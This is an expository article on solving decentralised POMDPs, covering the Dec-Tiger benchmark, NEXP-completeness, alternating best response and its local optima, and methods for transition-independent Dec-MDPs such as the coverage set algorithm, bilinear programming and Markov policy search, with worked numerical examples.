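# Three strategies for solving decentralised POMDPs: domain assumptions, restricted policy classes and pruned global search

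## What a decentralised POMDP is and why it is hard to solve

A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) models a team of agents that share one reward. Each agent chooses its own actions based on its own incomplete observations, and cannot see what the others observe while the team is acting. Oliehoek and Amato (2016), in *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, illustrate the model with robots that clear rubbish from an office. One robot can carry a small can, but a large can needs two robots, and each robot knows only its own battery level and what lies within range of its sensors. The model also fits sensor networks that track an intruder while saving power, and two network nodes that share a channel and waste it whenever both send at once.

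Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding a set of policies, one per agent and planned together in advance, that maximises the team's expected reward. In 2002, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that no algorithm can do this efficiently in general, even for two agents. Practical methods therefore make different compromises.

### The model

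The Dec-POMDP generalises two older models of a single agent. In a Markov decision process (MDP) the agent sees the exact state of the world at every step, picks an action and collects a reward, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP) the agent no longer sees the state. It receives an observation, such as a noisy sensor reading, that carries some information about it. A Dec-POMDP divides both the observations and the actions among several agents. It consists of

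- a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to n;
- a finite set S of states, with a probability distribution b₀ over the starting state;
- a finite set of actions for each agent (one action from each agent makes a joint action a);
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability of moving to state s′ when the team takes joint action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s, a), a single number for the whole team;
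- a finite set of observations for each agent (one from each makes a joint observation o);
- an observation function O(o | a, s′), the probability of joint observation o when joint action a has led to state s′;
- a horizon h, the number of decision steps.

The team aims to maximise the expected sum of rewards over the h steps. For problems that never end, a discount factor below 1 shrinks later rewards and keeps the sum finite.

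Agents do not see the rewards as they act. Oliehoek and Amato explain that a reward can reveal the state, and that anything an agent learns during execution should be included in its observations. The model treats communication as ordinary actions with ordinary effects. For example, one agent can communicate with another by marking a blackboard that the other can observe. If the agents' combined observations always reveal the state, the problem is a Dec-MDP. Each agent in a Dec-MDP still has only a partial view, because no agent sees the combined observations during execution.

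### Dec-Tiger

The standard small example is Dec-Tiger, which Nair, Tambe and colleagues introduced in 2003 in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*. Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and treasure is behind the other, and the tiger is equally likely to start behind either. At each step, each agent listens, opens the left door or opens the right door.

If both agents listen, the tiger stays where it is, and each agent independently hears it on the correct side with probability 0.85 and on the wrong side with probability 0.15. If either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to the left or right with probability 0.5 each, and each agent hears it on the left or right with probability 0.5 each, regardless of where the tiger is. The rewards are as follows.

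| Joint action | Tiger left | Tiger right |
|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
| Both open left | −50 | +20 |
| Both open right | +20 | −50 |
| One opens left, the other right | −100 | −100 |
| One listens, the other opens left | −101 | +9 |
| One listens, the other opens right | +9 | −101 |

The team does better when the agents act together, whether they are right or wrong. The penalty when both agents open the tiger's door is half the penalty when they open different doors.

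The reset after an agent opens a door is a little odd, because a partner that was listening at the time gets no sign that anything has happened, and the game carries on. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) concedes that it would arguably be more natural to end the episode there, or to let the agents see what was behind the door. But researchers have kept the original rules, and *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) still uses Dec-Tiger as a test case.

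### Policy trees and their number

An agent's local history is the sequence of observations it has received so far, and its policy assigns an action to every local history it might have. If the policy is deterministic, the history can omit the agent's own past actions, because the agent can work them out from its observations. Amato (2024) notes in *(A Partial Survey of) Decentralized, Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that some deterministic joint policy is always optimal, so considering only deterministic policies does not rule out an optimal solution.

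Such a policy can be drawn as a tree. The root holds the first action, and one branch for each possible observation leads to the next action. In Dec-Tiger, which has two observations, a tree for horizon h has 2ʰ − 1 nodes, and each node can hold any of three actions.

| Horizon | Nodes per tree | Policies per agent | Pairs of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
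| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | 205,891,132,094,649 |

Each extra step squares the number of policies per agent and then triples it, because a longer tree consists of one of three root actions and a shorter tree under each of the two observations. In general, the number of nodes grows exponentially with the horizon and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of nodes, so the number of policies grows doubly exponentially with the horizon. A computer that evaluated a million pairs of policies per second would need about six and a half years for Dec-Tiger at horizon 4. Oliehoek and Amato count about 1.3 × 10⁶⁰ pairs for Dec-Tiger at horizon 6, and about 7 × 10¹⁸⁷ at horizon 4 for a box-pushing problem with 100 states, four actions and five observations per agent.

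### What a joint policy is worth

The value of a joint policy π is the expected total reward when every agent follows its own part. It comes from a recursion. Write H for the joint history, meaning the local histories of all the agents side by side, and π(H) for the joint action that the separate policies produce there. Then

V(s, H) = R(s, π(H)) + Σ T(s′ | s, π(H)) · O(o | π(H), s′) · V(s′, Ho),

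where the sum runs over all next states s′ and joint observations o, and Ho is the history H with o added at the end. At the last step only the reward term remains. Averaging V over the starting distribution b₀, with empty histories, gives the value of the policy.

In one joint policy for Dec-Tiger at horizon 3, both agents follow the same tree. Each agent listens twice. If it hears the tiger on the same side both times, it opens the opposite door; otherwise it listens again. Each of the first two rounds gives the team a reward of −2, so its total is −4 before the last step. Each agent has then heard the tiger correctly twice with probability 0.85² = 0.7225, wrongly twice with probability 0.15² = 0.0225, and once each way with probability 0.255. Given the tiger's position, what one agent hears is independent of what the other hears, so the probability of each joint outcome is the product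 of the two agents' individual probabilities.

| Last step | Probability | Reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open the door to the riches | 0.5220 | +20 | +10.440 |
| One opens the door to the riches, the other listens | 0.3685 | +9 | +3.316 |
| Both listen | 0.0650 | −2 | −0.130 |
| The agents open different doors | 0.0325 | −100 | −3.251 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | 0.0115 | −101 | −1.159 |
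| Both open the tiger's door | 0.0005 | −50 | −0.025 |

The contributions add up to 9.19, and subtracting 4 leaves about 5.19. Always listening earns −6. Oliehoek and Amato give this tree, followed by both agents, as the optimal joint policy for horizon 3. (Nair and colleagues report a negative optimum at this horizon, which cannot be right for the tables they print, since the policy above is available and earns more.)

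Over two steps, the agents do better to listen twice than to listen once and then open a door. If they listened once and each then opened the door opposite to the sound it heard, they would open different doors in 25.5 per cent of cases. The two steps together would earn about −14.2, compared with −4 for listening twice.

### Why the agents share no belief about the state

In a POMDP, the single agent can keep a belief, which is a probability for each state, instead of remembering its whole history. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. The belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to future rewards, and most POMDP algorithms work with beliefs.

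An agent in a Dec-POMDP cannot do the same, because the update needs the joint action and the joint observation, and the agent knows only its own part of each. A probability for each state would not be enough anyway, because the best action also depends on what the partner will do. In Dec-Tiger, an agent that has heard the tiger on the left twice can be 97 per cent sure that it is there. If its partner follows the tree above, the agent's best action is to open the right door. The partner also opens the right door with probability 0.70, listens with probability 0.255 and opens the left door with probability 0.044. If the partner instead opens the left door at the third step whatever it hears, an agent with the same evidence about the tiger is certain to get −100 for opening the right door.

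The agent needs a probability distribution over states and its partner's histories, and it needs to know its partner's policy. Nair and colleagues describe a setting with centralised planning and decentralised execution. During execution, the agents do not know each other's observations or actions, but they do know each other's policies because one planner chose them all beforehand. However, the planner cannot compute any agent's belief until it has fixed the other agents' policies, which it is still trying to find. In *Decentralized Control of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Amato, Chowdhary and colleagues give the lack of a shared belief as one reason why POMDP algorithms do not carry over easily to decentralised problems.

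The separation also reduces the reward. If the two agents could pool their four hearings before the last step, then open the door that the majority favoured or listen again if there was a tie, that step would be worth about 17.0 instead of 9.19.

### What NEXP-complete means

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how much time or memory is needed to solve them as the input grows. Planning becomes a yes-or-no problem when we ask whether some joint policy earns at least K. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. EXP contains the problems it can solve in exponential time. NEXP is the exponential-time counterpart of NP, so checking a proposed solution may take exponential time, and the solution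 itself may be exponentially long. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates efficiently into it, which means that no problem in the class is harder.

For a finite horizon, solving an MDP is P-complete and solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete. Bernstein and colleagues proved that solving a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents is NEXP-complete, as long as the horizon is smaller than the number of states. The easy half of the proof shows that the problem is in NEXP. A joint policy is a table with exponentially many entries, so it takes exponential time to write down a guess, compute its value and compare that value with K.

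For the harder half of the proof, they translated tiling, a known NEXP-complete problem, into a Dec-POMDP. A tiling problem has a board of n by n squares, a set of tile types, and rules about which types may be side by side or one above the other. The task is to decide whether the whole board can be tiled under these rules with a particular type in the corner. Because the input gives n in binary, a short description can specify an enormous board.

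The construction is easiest to follow in the 2000 conference version, which reappeared online under the same title as Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013). The environment picks two squares at random, generating their positions bit by bit. Agent 1 sees only the position of one square and agent 2 only the position of the other, and then each agent names a tile type. The team receives a reward of −1 if the two answers break a rule, for instance by giving neighbouring squares types that do not match or giving the same square two different types, and 0 otherwise.

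In this game, a policy maps every position to a tile type, so it is a complete tiling of the board. An agent that saw both positions could choose a pair of answers to suit each pair of squares, without following a tiling. Separated agents each see only one position, so their answers must be right for every pair that might come up. The same-square check forces both agents to use the same tiling, and the neighbour checks force that tiling to be legal. The team can therefore expect a reward of 0 exactly when a legal tiling exists, so anyone who could solve Dec-POMDPs could also solve tiling.

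In this version the state records the relative position of the two squares, which neither agent can see. The 2002 proof covers two-agent Dec-MDPs, where the agents' combined observations must reveal the state, so the state can't contain information hidden from both agents. Bernstein and colleagues avoided this problem by using a game with five phases.

1. Select: the process picks one bit of each agent's position to remember, and shows it only to the other agent.
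2. Generate: each agent receives its own position, bit by bit, and the process forgets every bit except the remembered ones.
3. Query: each agent names a tile type.
4. Echo: the agents repeat their positions bit by bit, and the process works out from their answers whether the squares coincide or touch.
5. Test: the process checks the tile types against the rules.

The team loses reward if an agent misreports the remembered bit. Since the agent does not know which of its bits that is, it has to echo all of them truthfully. The echo comes after the query so that the agents learn how their squares are related only when it is too late to change their tiles. Hidden state alone therefore cannot explain the hardness, which arises even when the agents jointly know the full state, provided that no single agent knows all of it.

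P and NEXP are provably different classes, so no polynomial-time algorithm for Dec-POMDPs exists. If EXP and NEXP also differ, as is widely assumed, the worst case takes more than exponential time. Oliehoek and Amato cite a 2003 result by Rabinovich and colleagues that even finding a joint policy within a fixed margin ε of the optimum is NEXP-complete. Over an infinite horizon, the problem is undecidable. Some special cases are easier, especially those in which the agents do not affect each other's movements or observations. All of these results concern the worst case and do not establish how long any particular problem takes.

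### Improving one policy at a time

One way to avoid searching all pairs of policies is to search one agent's policies at a time. Nair and colleagues' algorithm, Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies (JESP), does this through alternating best response. It starts from an arbitrary joint policy, holds every agent's policy fixed except one, and replaces that one with a best response, the policy that gives the team the highest value given the others. It then moves on to the next agent, and stops when no agent can improve the result alone. The value never falls and the number of policies is finite, so the process must end.

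The simple version of JESP finds each best response by trying every policy the agent has. A faster version treats the partner, whose policy is fixed, as part of the environment. The agent then faces an ordinary POMDP and can keep a belief over its hidden state, which consists of the world's state and the partner's local history. On Dec-Tiger at horizon 3, the simple version took 317,800 milliseconds, while the faster version's time rounded to zero. At horizon 7 the faster version took about 30 seconds, 22 times as long as at horizon 6. Its running time still grows exponentially with the horizon, but no longer doubly exponentially.

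However, the process can stop at a local optimum, a joint policy that no agent can improve alone but that several agents could improve by changing together. This can happen even in a team game where two agents each choose A or B once, without communicating. The team earns 2 if both choose A and 6 if both choose B, but loses 10 if they differ. Suppose agent 1 revises its choice first.

| Start (agent 1, agent 2) | After agent 1 revises | After agent 2 revises | Reward |
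|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | A, A | A, A | 2 |
| A, B | B, B | B, B | 6 |
| B, A | A, A | A, A | 2 |
| B, B | B, B | B, B | 6 |

Agent 2's starting choice determines the outcome if agent 1 revises first, and agent 1's does if agent 2 revises first. Once both agents play A, the team's reward would fall from 2 to −10 if either switched to B alone, so neither switches, even though both would gain from switching together.

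The same thing happens in Dec-Tiger at horizon 3. If both agents initially always listen, the value is −6. Agent 1's best response is to listen twice and open a door only if its two hearings agree, which raises the value to −0.28. Agent 2's best response is the same policy, which brings the team to the optimum of 5.19. But if both agents initially open the left door at every step, the tiger's position is reset at random each time and neither agent hears anything useful. When one agent always opens the left door, the team averages −15 per step if the other does the same, −46 if it listens and −100 if it opens the right door. Neither agent therefore changes its policy, and the process stops at −45.

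Nair and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested a second set of rewards, which removes the penalty for jointly opening the right-hand door when the tiger is behind it. At horizon 2, the best joint policy is then to open that door together twice, which is worth 20 by their tables, but some runs settled on always listening, worth −4. Random restarts found the optimum. In the two-action game, each random start has an even chance of reaching 6, so the chance that ten starts all miss it is 1 in 1,024. In larger problems, nobody knows beforehand what share of starting policies leads to the best one, so the same calculation isn't possible, and Oliehoek and Amato warn that a local optimum can be arbitrarily bad.

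### Three strategies

Methods that go beyond plain alternation follow three broad strategies.

Domain assumptions shrink the problem before the search begins. The planner might assume that agents never affect each other's movements, that only neighbours share rewards, or that all agents are interchangeable. The right assumption can make it feasible to find an exact solution or to plan for a very large team. The resulting methods are less general, and Dec-Tiger violates the first assumption because either agent can reset the tiger for both.

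Restricted policy classes leave the problem as it is and limit what an agent may remember, for example to its latest observation or to a handful of memory states, so policies stay small however long the horizon is. The planner will miss any better policy outside the class, and the loss can be large where older observations matter. In Dec-Tiger, for example, an agent that remembered only its latest observation could not tell whether its two observations agreed.

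Pruned global search keeps the general model and the full range of policies, but tries to avoid examining most of those policies. It can discard dominated policies, which the team never needs, or whole families of joint policies whose most optimistic value estimate is lower than the value of a solution already found. If the pruning is sound and the search finishes, the result is optimal. However, the running time is unpredictable because the amount that can be safely pruned varies between problems, and in the worst case it is too little to avoid the doubly exponential growth.

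## Agents that do not affect each other's movements: the coverage set algorithm

Some teams have agents that work in separate places and never get in each other's way. Their plans still have to fit together, because part of the team's reward depends on what several of them do. Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues (2004) developed the coverage set algorithm for such teams in *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*. To their knowledge, it was the first algorithm to solve a non-trivial class of Dec-MDPs optimally in reasonable time.

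The main example is a group of Mars rovers. Each rover explores its own area and has no contact with the others until the next exchange with ground control. A few sites lie on the border between two areas, so two rovers can visit them. If both run the same experiment there, the second set of data adds little. But photographs of the same rock from different sides may be worth more together than apart, because they help to build a 3D model.

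### Three kinds of independence

The definitions require a state that splits into one part per agent, s = (s₁, …, sₙ), where sᵢ is agent i's local state. For a rover, this could be its position, the data it has collected and the time left in the day. A problem has transition independence if each local state changes only through its own previous value and its own agent's action:

P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) × … × Pₙ(sₙ′ | sₙ, aₙ).

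*Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) describes a test problem in which two robots try to meet on a grid. Each move succeeds with a certain probability, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. If the two robots' success probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, both move as intended with probability 0.72, wherever they are.

Observation independence is the same condition for what the agents see:

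O(o | s, a, s′) = O₁(o₁ | s₁, a₁, s₁′) × … × Oₙ(oₙ | sₙ, aₙ, sₙ′).

Under the independence assumption, no rover can detect even a faint trace of another's actions, such as a marker left on a rock.

Reward independence means that the team's reward has the form

R(s, a) = f(R₁(s₁, a₁), …, Rₙ(sₙ, aₙ)),

where f rises whenever any one of the local rewards rises. The simplest case is a sum. The meeting problem does not have this property, because the value of standing on a square depends on whether the other robot is there too.

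In a Dec-MDP, the agents' combined observations reveal the state. If transitions and observations are also independent, each agent sees its own local state exactly, as *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011; first appeared in 2004) proves. One agent's observations carry no information about the other's local state, so if the two sets of observations together reveal both local states, each agent's observations must reveal its own local state.

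### Why an agent can forget its history

In a general Dec-POMDP, an agent needs its whole local history because it contains clues about what its partner has seen and will do. When the agents do not influence each other, the history contains no such clues. Goldman and Zilberstein used this to show that the current local state is enough. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec, 2012) gives a more general proof that works backwards from the last step.

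1. Fix any policy π₂ for agent 2. At the last step, agent 1 has a local history h₁ and picks the action a₁ that maximises Σ P(h₂ | h₁) · R(s₁, s₂, a₁, π₂(h₂)), summed over agent 2's possible histories h₂, each of which ends in a local state s₂.
2. Nothing that agent 1 has seen depends on what happened to agent 2, so P(h₂ | h₁) = P(h₂).
3. The sum now depends on h₁ only through the current local state s₁. The same action is therefore best after every history that ends in s₁.
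4. One step earlier, the future value depends on agent 1's history only through its next local state, so the same argument applies. Repeating it covers every step back to the start.

The agent must still know what time it is, since a rover with one hour of daylight left should not start a two-hour job. Its policy is therefore a table with one action for each local state at each step, which is much smaller than a policy tree. For horizon 10, an agent with two possible observations and a known starting position must specify 1,023 actions in a tree but only 19 in a table.

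The proof has a gap if the agents share random surroundings. Becker and colleagues let the state include external features, such as weather and time, that affect the agents but that no agent controls. Time causes no problem because it is predictable, but weather can cause one. If rain yesterday slowed both rovers, a rover that remembers the rain knows something about where its partner is now, and step 2 fails. Goldman and Zilberstein exclude random shared features from their analysis for this kind of reason and leave that case open.

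### How much easier the problem becomes

| Problem | What an agent must remember | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Dec-MDP with independent transitions, observations and rewards | Local state and time | P-complete |
| Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations, one joint goal and equal action costs | Local state and time | P-complete |
| Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations, general joint reward | Local state and time | NP-complete |
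| As above, but the combined observations do not reveal the state | Its whole local history (conjecture) | Left open by Goldman and Zilberstein |
| Dec-MDP with dependent transitions | Its whole local history | NEXP-complete |

When all three kinds of independence hold, the team problem splits into separate MDPs. Each agent maximises its own reward, which can only help the team. A problem with a single goal is nearly as simple. If two robots must meet at one fixed landing site and every move carries the same penalty, each should take its quickest route.

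The problem becomes NP-complete with a joint reward because the best table for one agent depends on the other agent's table. The tables stay small, so a computer can check a proposed pair in polynomial time, but there are exponentially many pairs. The problem is hard even when each agent makes only one decision. In the problem that Becker and colleagues use for their proof, two agents each see a random number and choose an action, and the penalty depends on both numbers and both actions.

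The complexity rises to NEXP because histories matter again once agents can affect each other's movements, and a policy may then need exponentially many entries. This is true even if every agent sees its own local state perfectly. Treating each agent's latest observation as its local state puts any Dec-MDP into this form. The observations together determine the state of the world, so no information is lost, and only the transitions remain dependent. The hardness result of Bernstein and colleagues for general Dec-MDPs therefore applies.

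### The coverage set algorithm

The algorithm is for the NP-complete case. It starts by expressing the joint reward in terms of events. An event is something that one agent can accomplish, such as collecting data at site 4. Formally, it is a set of triples of a local state, an action and the next local state. The rover might start collecting with eight hours left or with six, so the set contains triples for both. An event may happen at most once in a run.

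The joint reward is then a list of entries. Entry k consists of an event E₁ₖ for agent 1, an event E₂ₖ for agent 2, and an amount cₖ that the team gains if both happen. The amount is negative when the work is redundant. For example, if each rover earns r for collecting data at a site, but the two sets of data together are worth only 1.5r, then cₖ for that site is −0.5r.

Because the agents are independent, the probability that both events happen is the product of their separate probabilities. A pair of policies is therefore worth

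V(π₁, π₂) = V₁(π₁) + V₂(π₂) + Σₖ cₖ · P(E₁ₖ | π₁) · P(E₂ₖ | π₂),

where V₁ and V₂ are the values of the agents' own work.

To respond to agent 2's policy, agent 1 needs only the probabilities xₖ = P(E₂ₖ | π₂). The algorithm adds cₖxₖ to agent 1's reward for its own event k, which gives agent 1 the whole expected joint reward. The result is an ordinary single-agent problem, the augmented MDP, which standard dynamic programming solves in polynomial time.

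In the augmented MDP, policy π₁ has value V₁(π₁) + Σₖ cₖ · P(E₁ₖ | π₁) · xₖ. For a fixed π₁, this value is linear in the probabilities xₖ. Its graph is a straight line over the interval from 0 to 1 if the list has one entry, and a plane over a square if it has two. The policies that are best for at least one choice of the xₖ are those whose graphs form the upper surface. Becker and colleagues call this set of policies the optimal coverage set.

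The algorithm finds this set by first solving the augmented MDP at the corners of the range of probabilities. It then solves the augmented MDP at the points where the lines or planes found so far cross on the upper surface. It adds any better policy to the set, which creates new crossing points. When no crossing point yields a better policy, the set is complete, because a linear function that is highest at every corner of a region is also highest everywhere inside it.

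Finally, the algorithm computes agent 2's best response to each policy in agent 1's coverage set and keeps the pair with the highest value. This pair is optimal. In any optimal joint policy, agent 1's policy is a best response to agent 2's, so the coverage set contains an equally good response.

### Two rovers and a boulder

Suppose two rovers each have two hours of daylight. Each has its own main site, worth 6, which takes one or two hours with equal probability, and its own small site, worth 2, which takes one hour. Both can also photograph the same boulder from opposite sides, which takes each rover one hour. Each photograph is worth 1, and the team earns an extra 8 if both are taken. Driving takes no time, and unfinished work earns nothing.

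A rover has time for at most two jobs, so it has six possible orders. Three of them matter.

| Plan | Value of the rover's own work | Chance of a photograph | Value if the partner takes one with probability x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main site, then small site | 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Main site, then boulder | 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 6.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 + 4x |
| Boulder, then main site | 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 | 1 | 4 + 8x |

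The other orders are never best. The boulder and the small site, in either order, are worth 3 + 8x, and the small site followed by the main site is worth 5.

The algorithm first solves the augmented MDP at x = 0, where the best plan is to do the main site and then the small site, worth 7. At x = 1 the best plan is to start with the boulder, worth 12. The lines for these two plans cross at x = 0.375, where both are worth 7. Solving the augmented MDP at that point gives a better plan, doing the main site and then the boulder, worth 8. Its line crosses the other two at x = 0.125 and x = 0.625. The algorithm finds no better plan at either point, so the coverage set is complete after solving five augmented MDPs.

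| Rover 1's plan | x | Rover 2's best response | Team value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main site, then small site | 0 | The same plan, worth 7 | 7 + 7 = 14 |
| Main site, then boulder | 0.5 | The same plan, worth 8.5 | 6.5 + 8.5 = 15 |
| Boulder, then main site | 1 | The same plan, worth 12 | 4 + 12 = 16 |

Both rovers should go to the boulder first. All three pairs are local optima, so alternating best response would stay at a pair with value 14 or 15 if it started there. The coverage set algorithm finds the best pair because it compares all three.

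### The original experiments

Becker and colleagues tested the algorithm on 200 random problems with two rovers, five sites per rover and ten units of time. Each rover had 50 local states, and the world had 250 states. The length of each job was uncertain, and a rover collected at about half of its sites on average. They tried to solve each problem with two, three and four shared sites, and gave up on a problem if its coverage set passed 600 policies.

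| Shared sites | Problems solved | Average coverage set | Average MDPs solved to find the set | Average MDPs solved to prove it complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 59 | 59 | 282 |
| 3 | 79% | 217 | 217 | 6,549 |
| 4 | 76% | 230 | 230 | 52,468 |

The averages cover only the solved problems, so they understate how quickly the difficulty grows. With four shared sites, the fastest problem took about 1.5 seconds on a 2.8 GHz Pentium 4 and the slowest about four hours. Each shared site adds a dimension to the range of probabilities, and the number of crossing points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The number of local states matters much less, because the dynamic programming time grows only polynomially with it.

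The algorithm spends most of its time proving that its coverage set is complete. The first joint policy it produced was nearly always worth more than 90 per cent of the optimum. After 1,000 crossing points it had found the optimum in 88 per cent of the problems with four shared sites and was within 1 per cent of it in the rest, although a full run examined 18 million crossing points on average. It therefore works well as an approximate method, but a user who stops it early cannot tell how close the current answer is to the optimum.

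With more than two agents, xₖ becomes the probability that all the other agents in entry k do their part. An agent needs dimensions only for the entries it takes part in, so adding agents does not enlarge any single coverage set as long as each agent shares only a few tasks. The hard part is then the final search, which has to combine policies from several coverage sets and which Becker and colleagues did not test.

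### Bilinear programming

Petrik and Zilberstein (2014), in *A Bilinear Programming Approach for Multiagent Planning*, which first appeared in 2009, removed much of the cost of the proof. They describe a policy by the probability that the agent visits each local state and takes each action there. Write u for agent 1's list of these probabilities and w for agent 2's. The planning problem is then to maximise

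r₁ · u + r₂ · w + Σ R(i, j) · u(i) · w(j),

where r₁ and r₂ are the local rewards, and R(i, j) is the joint reward when agent 1 goes through state-action pair i and agent 2 through pair j. Linear constraints make sure that each agent enters every state as often as it leaves it. The problem is called bilinear because it becomes an ordinary linear program as soon as either u or w is fixed. Solving for u and w in turn gives alternating best response again, with the same local optima.

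Their own algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of agent 1's best response. In the boulder example, the best response is worth 7 at x = 0 and 12 at x = 1. Its value is a convex function of x, so between these points it cannot exceed the straight line 7 + 5x. It also cannot fall below the value of either plan already found. The gap between the bounds is widest at x = 0.375, where it is 8.875 − 7 = 1.875. The best pair found so far is worth 16, so the optimum is at most 17.875. The algorithm always solves the augmented MDP next at the point with the widest gap. Doing so at x = 0.375 shrinks the widest gap to 0.6. A user can stop the algorithm at any time and have a bound on how far the best pair found is from the optimum. The algorithm also skips regions where no policy could beat the current best.

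The number of dimensions still determines how hard a problem is, and Petrik and Zilberstein found a way to reduce it automatically. In their tests, two rovers had six sites each and 15 units of time, which gives 180 state-action pairs per rover. They reduced these to five dimensions, one for each shared site, by analysing the reward matrix. Becker and colleagues had obtained the same reduction by defining events by hand.

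The new method solved all 200 problems with four shared sites optimally, in less than a second on average. Petrik and Zilberstein call this about 10,000 times faster than the coverage set algorithm. That figure is generous, because they seem to compare their average with the older algorithm's slowest run of four hours (14,400 seconds), on similar but not identical problems and on a different computer. The gain is still large, since the coverage set algorithm left a quarter of its problems unsolved. CPLEX, a standard commercial optimiser, solved none of the new problems within 30 minutes when given the direct formulation.

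The effort this approach needs for a given accuracy still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so it suits agents that share few tasks. It also handles only two agents, or larger teams that split into two groups where each joint reward involves one agent from each group.

### Heuristic search

Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec instead searched directly through the small policy tables. Their algorithm, Markov policy search, builds a joint policy forwards in time. At each step it chooses a decision rule for the team, which assigns each agent an action for each of its local states. It evaluates a rule using the probability distribution over states that the earlier rules have produced. Later work on occupancy states extended this idea to general Dec-POMDPs.

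The search's initial upper bound comes from an easier problem in which all agents see the whole state, because the real team can never do better than that. Its lower bound is the value of the best policy found so far. At each step, the search follows the most promising rule and updates both bounds. It stops when they are close enough.

Larger problems have too many rules to list. On an 8-by-8 grid, each robot has 64 positions and five actions, so there are about 5 × 10⁴⁴ rules per robot for a single step. Dibangoye and colleagues therefore use a constraint solver to choose the rules, with one variable for each agent and local state. The version that listed every rule ran out of memory on all the large problems.

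The table gives some of their running times in seconds. A dash means no solution was reported for that method. GMAA*-ICE is an exact solver for general Dec-POMDPs that searches over history-dependent policies.

| Problem | World states | Horizon | GMAA*-ICE | Bilinear program | Markov policy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting on a 3-by-3 grid | 81 | 5 | 4.38 | 571.2 | 0.13 |
| Meeting on a 3-by-3 grid | 81 | 1,000 | – | – | 33.6 |
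| Meeting on an 8-by-8 grid | 4,096 | 5 | 12.55 | – | 5.05 |
| Meeting on an 8-by-8 grid | 4,096 | 100 | – | – | 214.7 |
| Navigation (ISR) | 8,100 | 2 | 0.71 | 3,225.8 | 2.39 |
| Navigation (ISR) | 8,100 | 100 | – | – | 1,294.3 |
| Navigation (Pentagon) | 9,801 | 50 | – | – | 1,033.7 |

On the navigation problems, the general solver was faster than Markov policy search at horizon 2 but soon failed as the horizon grew, while Markov policy search reached horizon 100 on several large maps. The times come from different machines, and the bilinear program ran in a generic version without the refinements described above, which the researchers expected to make a difference of no more than a factor of ten. The bilinear method is also poorly suited to meeting problems, because the joint reward can depend on every position at every step and the number of dimensions grows with the horizon.

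Markov policy search also handles more agents. On random problems in which the reward tied all the agents together, it solved teams of six at horizon 10 in about 5,000 seconds, and teams of ten in about 40,000 seconds on a more powerful machine. Its running time depended little on the number of interactions between the agents, unlike that of the coverage set algorithm.

Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues then improved the bounds in *Producing Efficient Error-bounded Solutions for Transition Independent Decentralized MDPs* (2013). In the 2012 algorithm, a bound computed for one probability distribution over states gives no information about any other distribution. They proved that the optimal value is a convex function of the distribution, made up of linear pieces, so one computation can tighten the bounds for many distributions at once. They solved problems with up to 14 agents and added a version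 for infinite horizons whose solutions come within any chosen margin of the optimum.

### One shared door

All these methods depend on transition independence, which fails when one agent can block another. Suppose two robots stand on opposite sides of a door that only one can use at a time. Robot 1 gets through with probability 0.9 if robot 2 waits, but neither gets through if both try at once. The product formula can't represent this, because it uses the same probability for robot 1's attempt whatever robot 2 does.

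The argument that an agent can ignore its past also fails. Suppose robot 2 tries the door with probability 0.5. If robot 1 tries and fails, the probability that robot 2 was also trying rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.91. Robot 1 now has good evidence about where its partner is, but a policy that depends only on its local state cannot use that evidence, because robot 1 is still in the same place and its local state has not changed.

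Goldman and Zilberstein give similar examples. Two rovers that push the same obstacle from opposite sides affect each other's movements. If a site has room for only one robot, a robot that finds itself there learns that the other is elsewhere. A rover that switches on a torch can change what its partner sees, which breaks observation independence.

Agents can share a resource without violating the assumption that they do not affect each other's movements, provided that overuse only costs the team money. Becker and colleagues suggest a problem in which two agents draw on a common supply, and the team pays a penalty for extra units if they use too much. The penalty is part of the joint reward, and neither agent observes it during the run. But if the supply can run out, the assumption fails, because the second agent to arrive may find it empty, and its options then depend on what the first agent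 did.

Sometimes a modeller can restore independence by describing the problem differently. Becker and colleagues let several drones occupy the same grid square because each square represents a mile of airspace. In the door example, the planner could reserve odd-numbered steps for robot 1 and even-numbered steps for robot 2. Each robot's movement then depends only on its own position, its own action and the clock, but a robot has to wait for its turn even when no other robot needs the door.

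Work on weakly coupled agents allows them to influence each other, but only through a few events. Becker and colleagues report that they also applied the coverage set algorithm to agents with independent rewards but dependent transitions. The idea carries over because, if robot 1 has to unlock a door before robot 2 can pass, robot 2 needs to know only how likely the door is to be open. But this case takes more computation, because that probability changes over time. A single door can therefore need a separate dimension for every step at which robot 1 might unlock it, whereas a shared site needs only one. Robot 2 must also remember whether it has already found the door locked.

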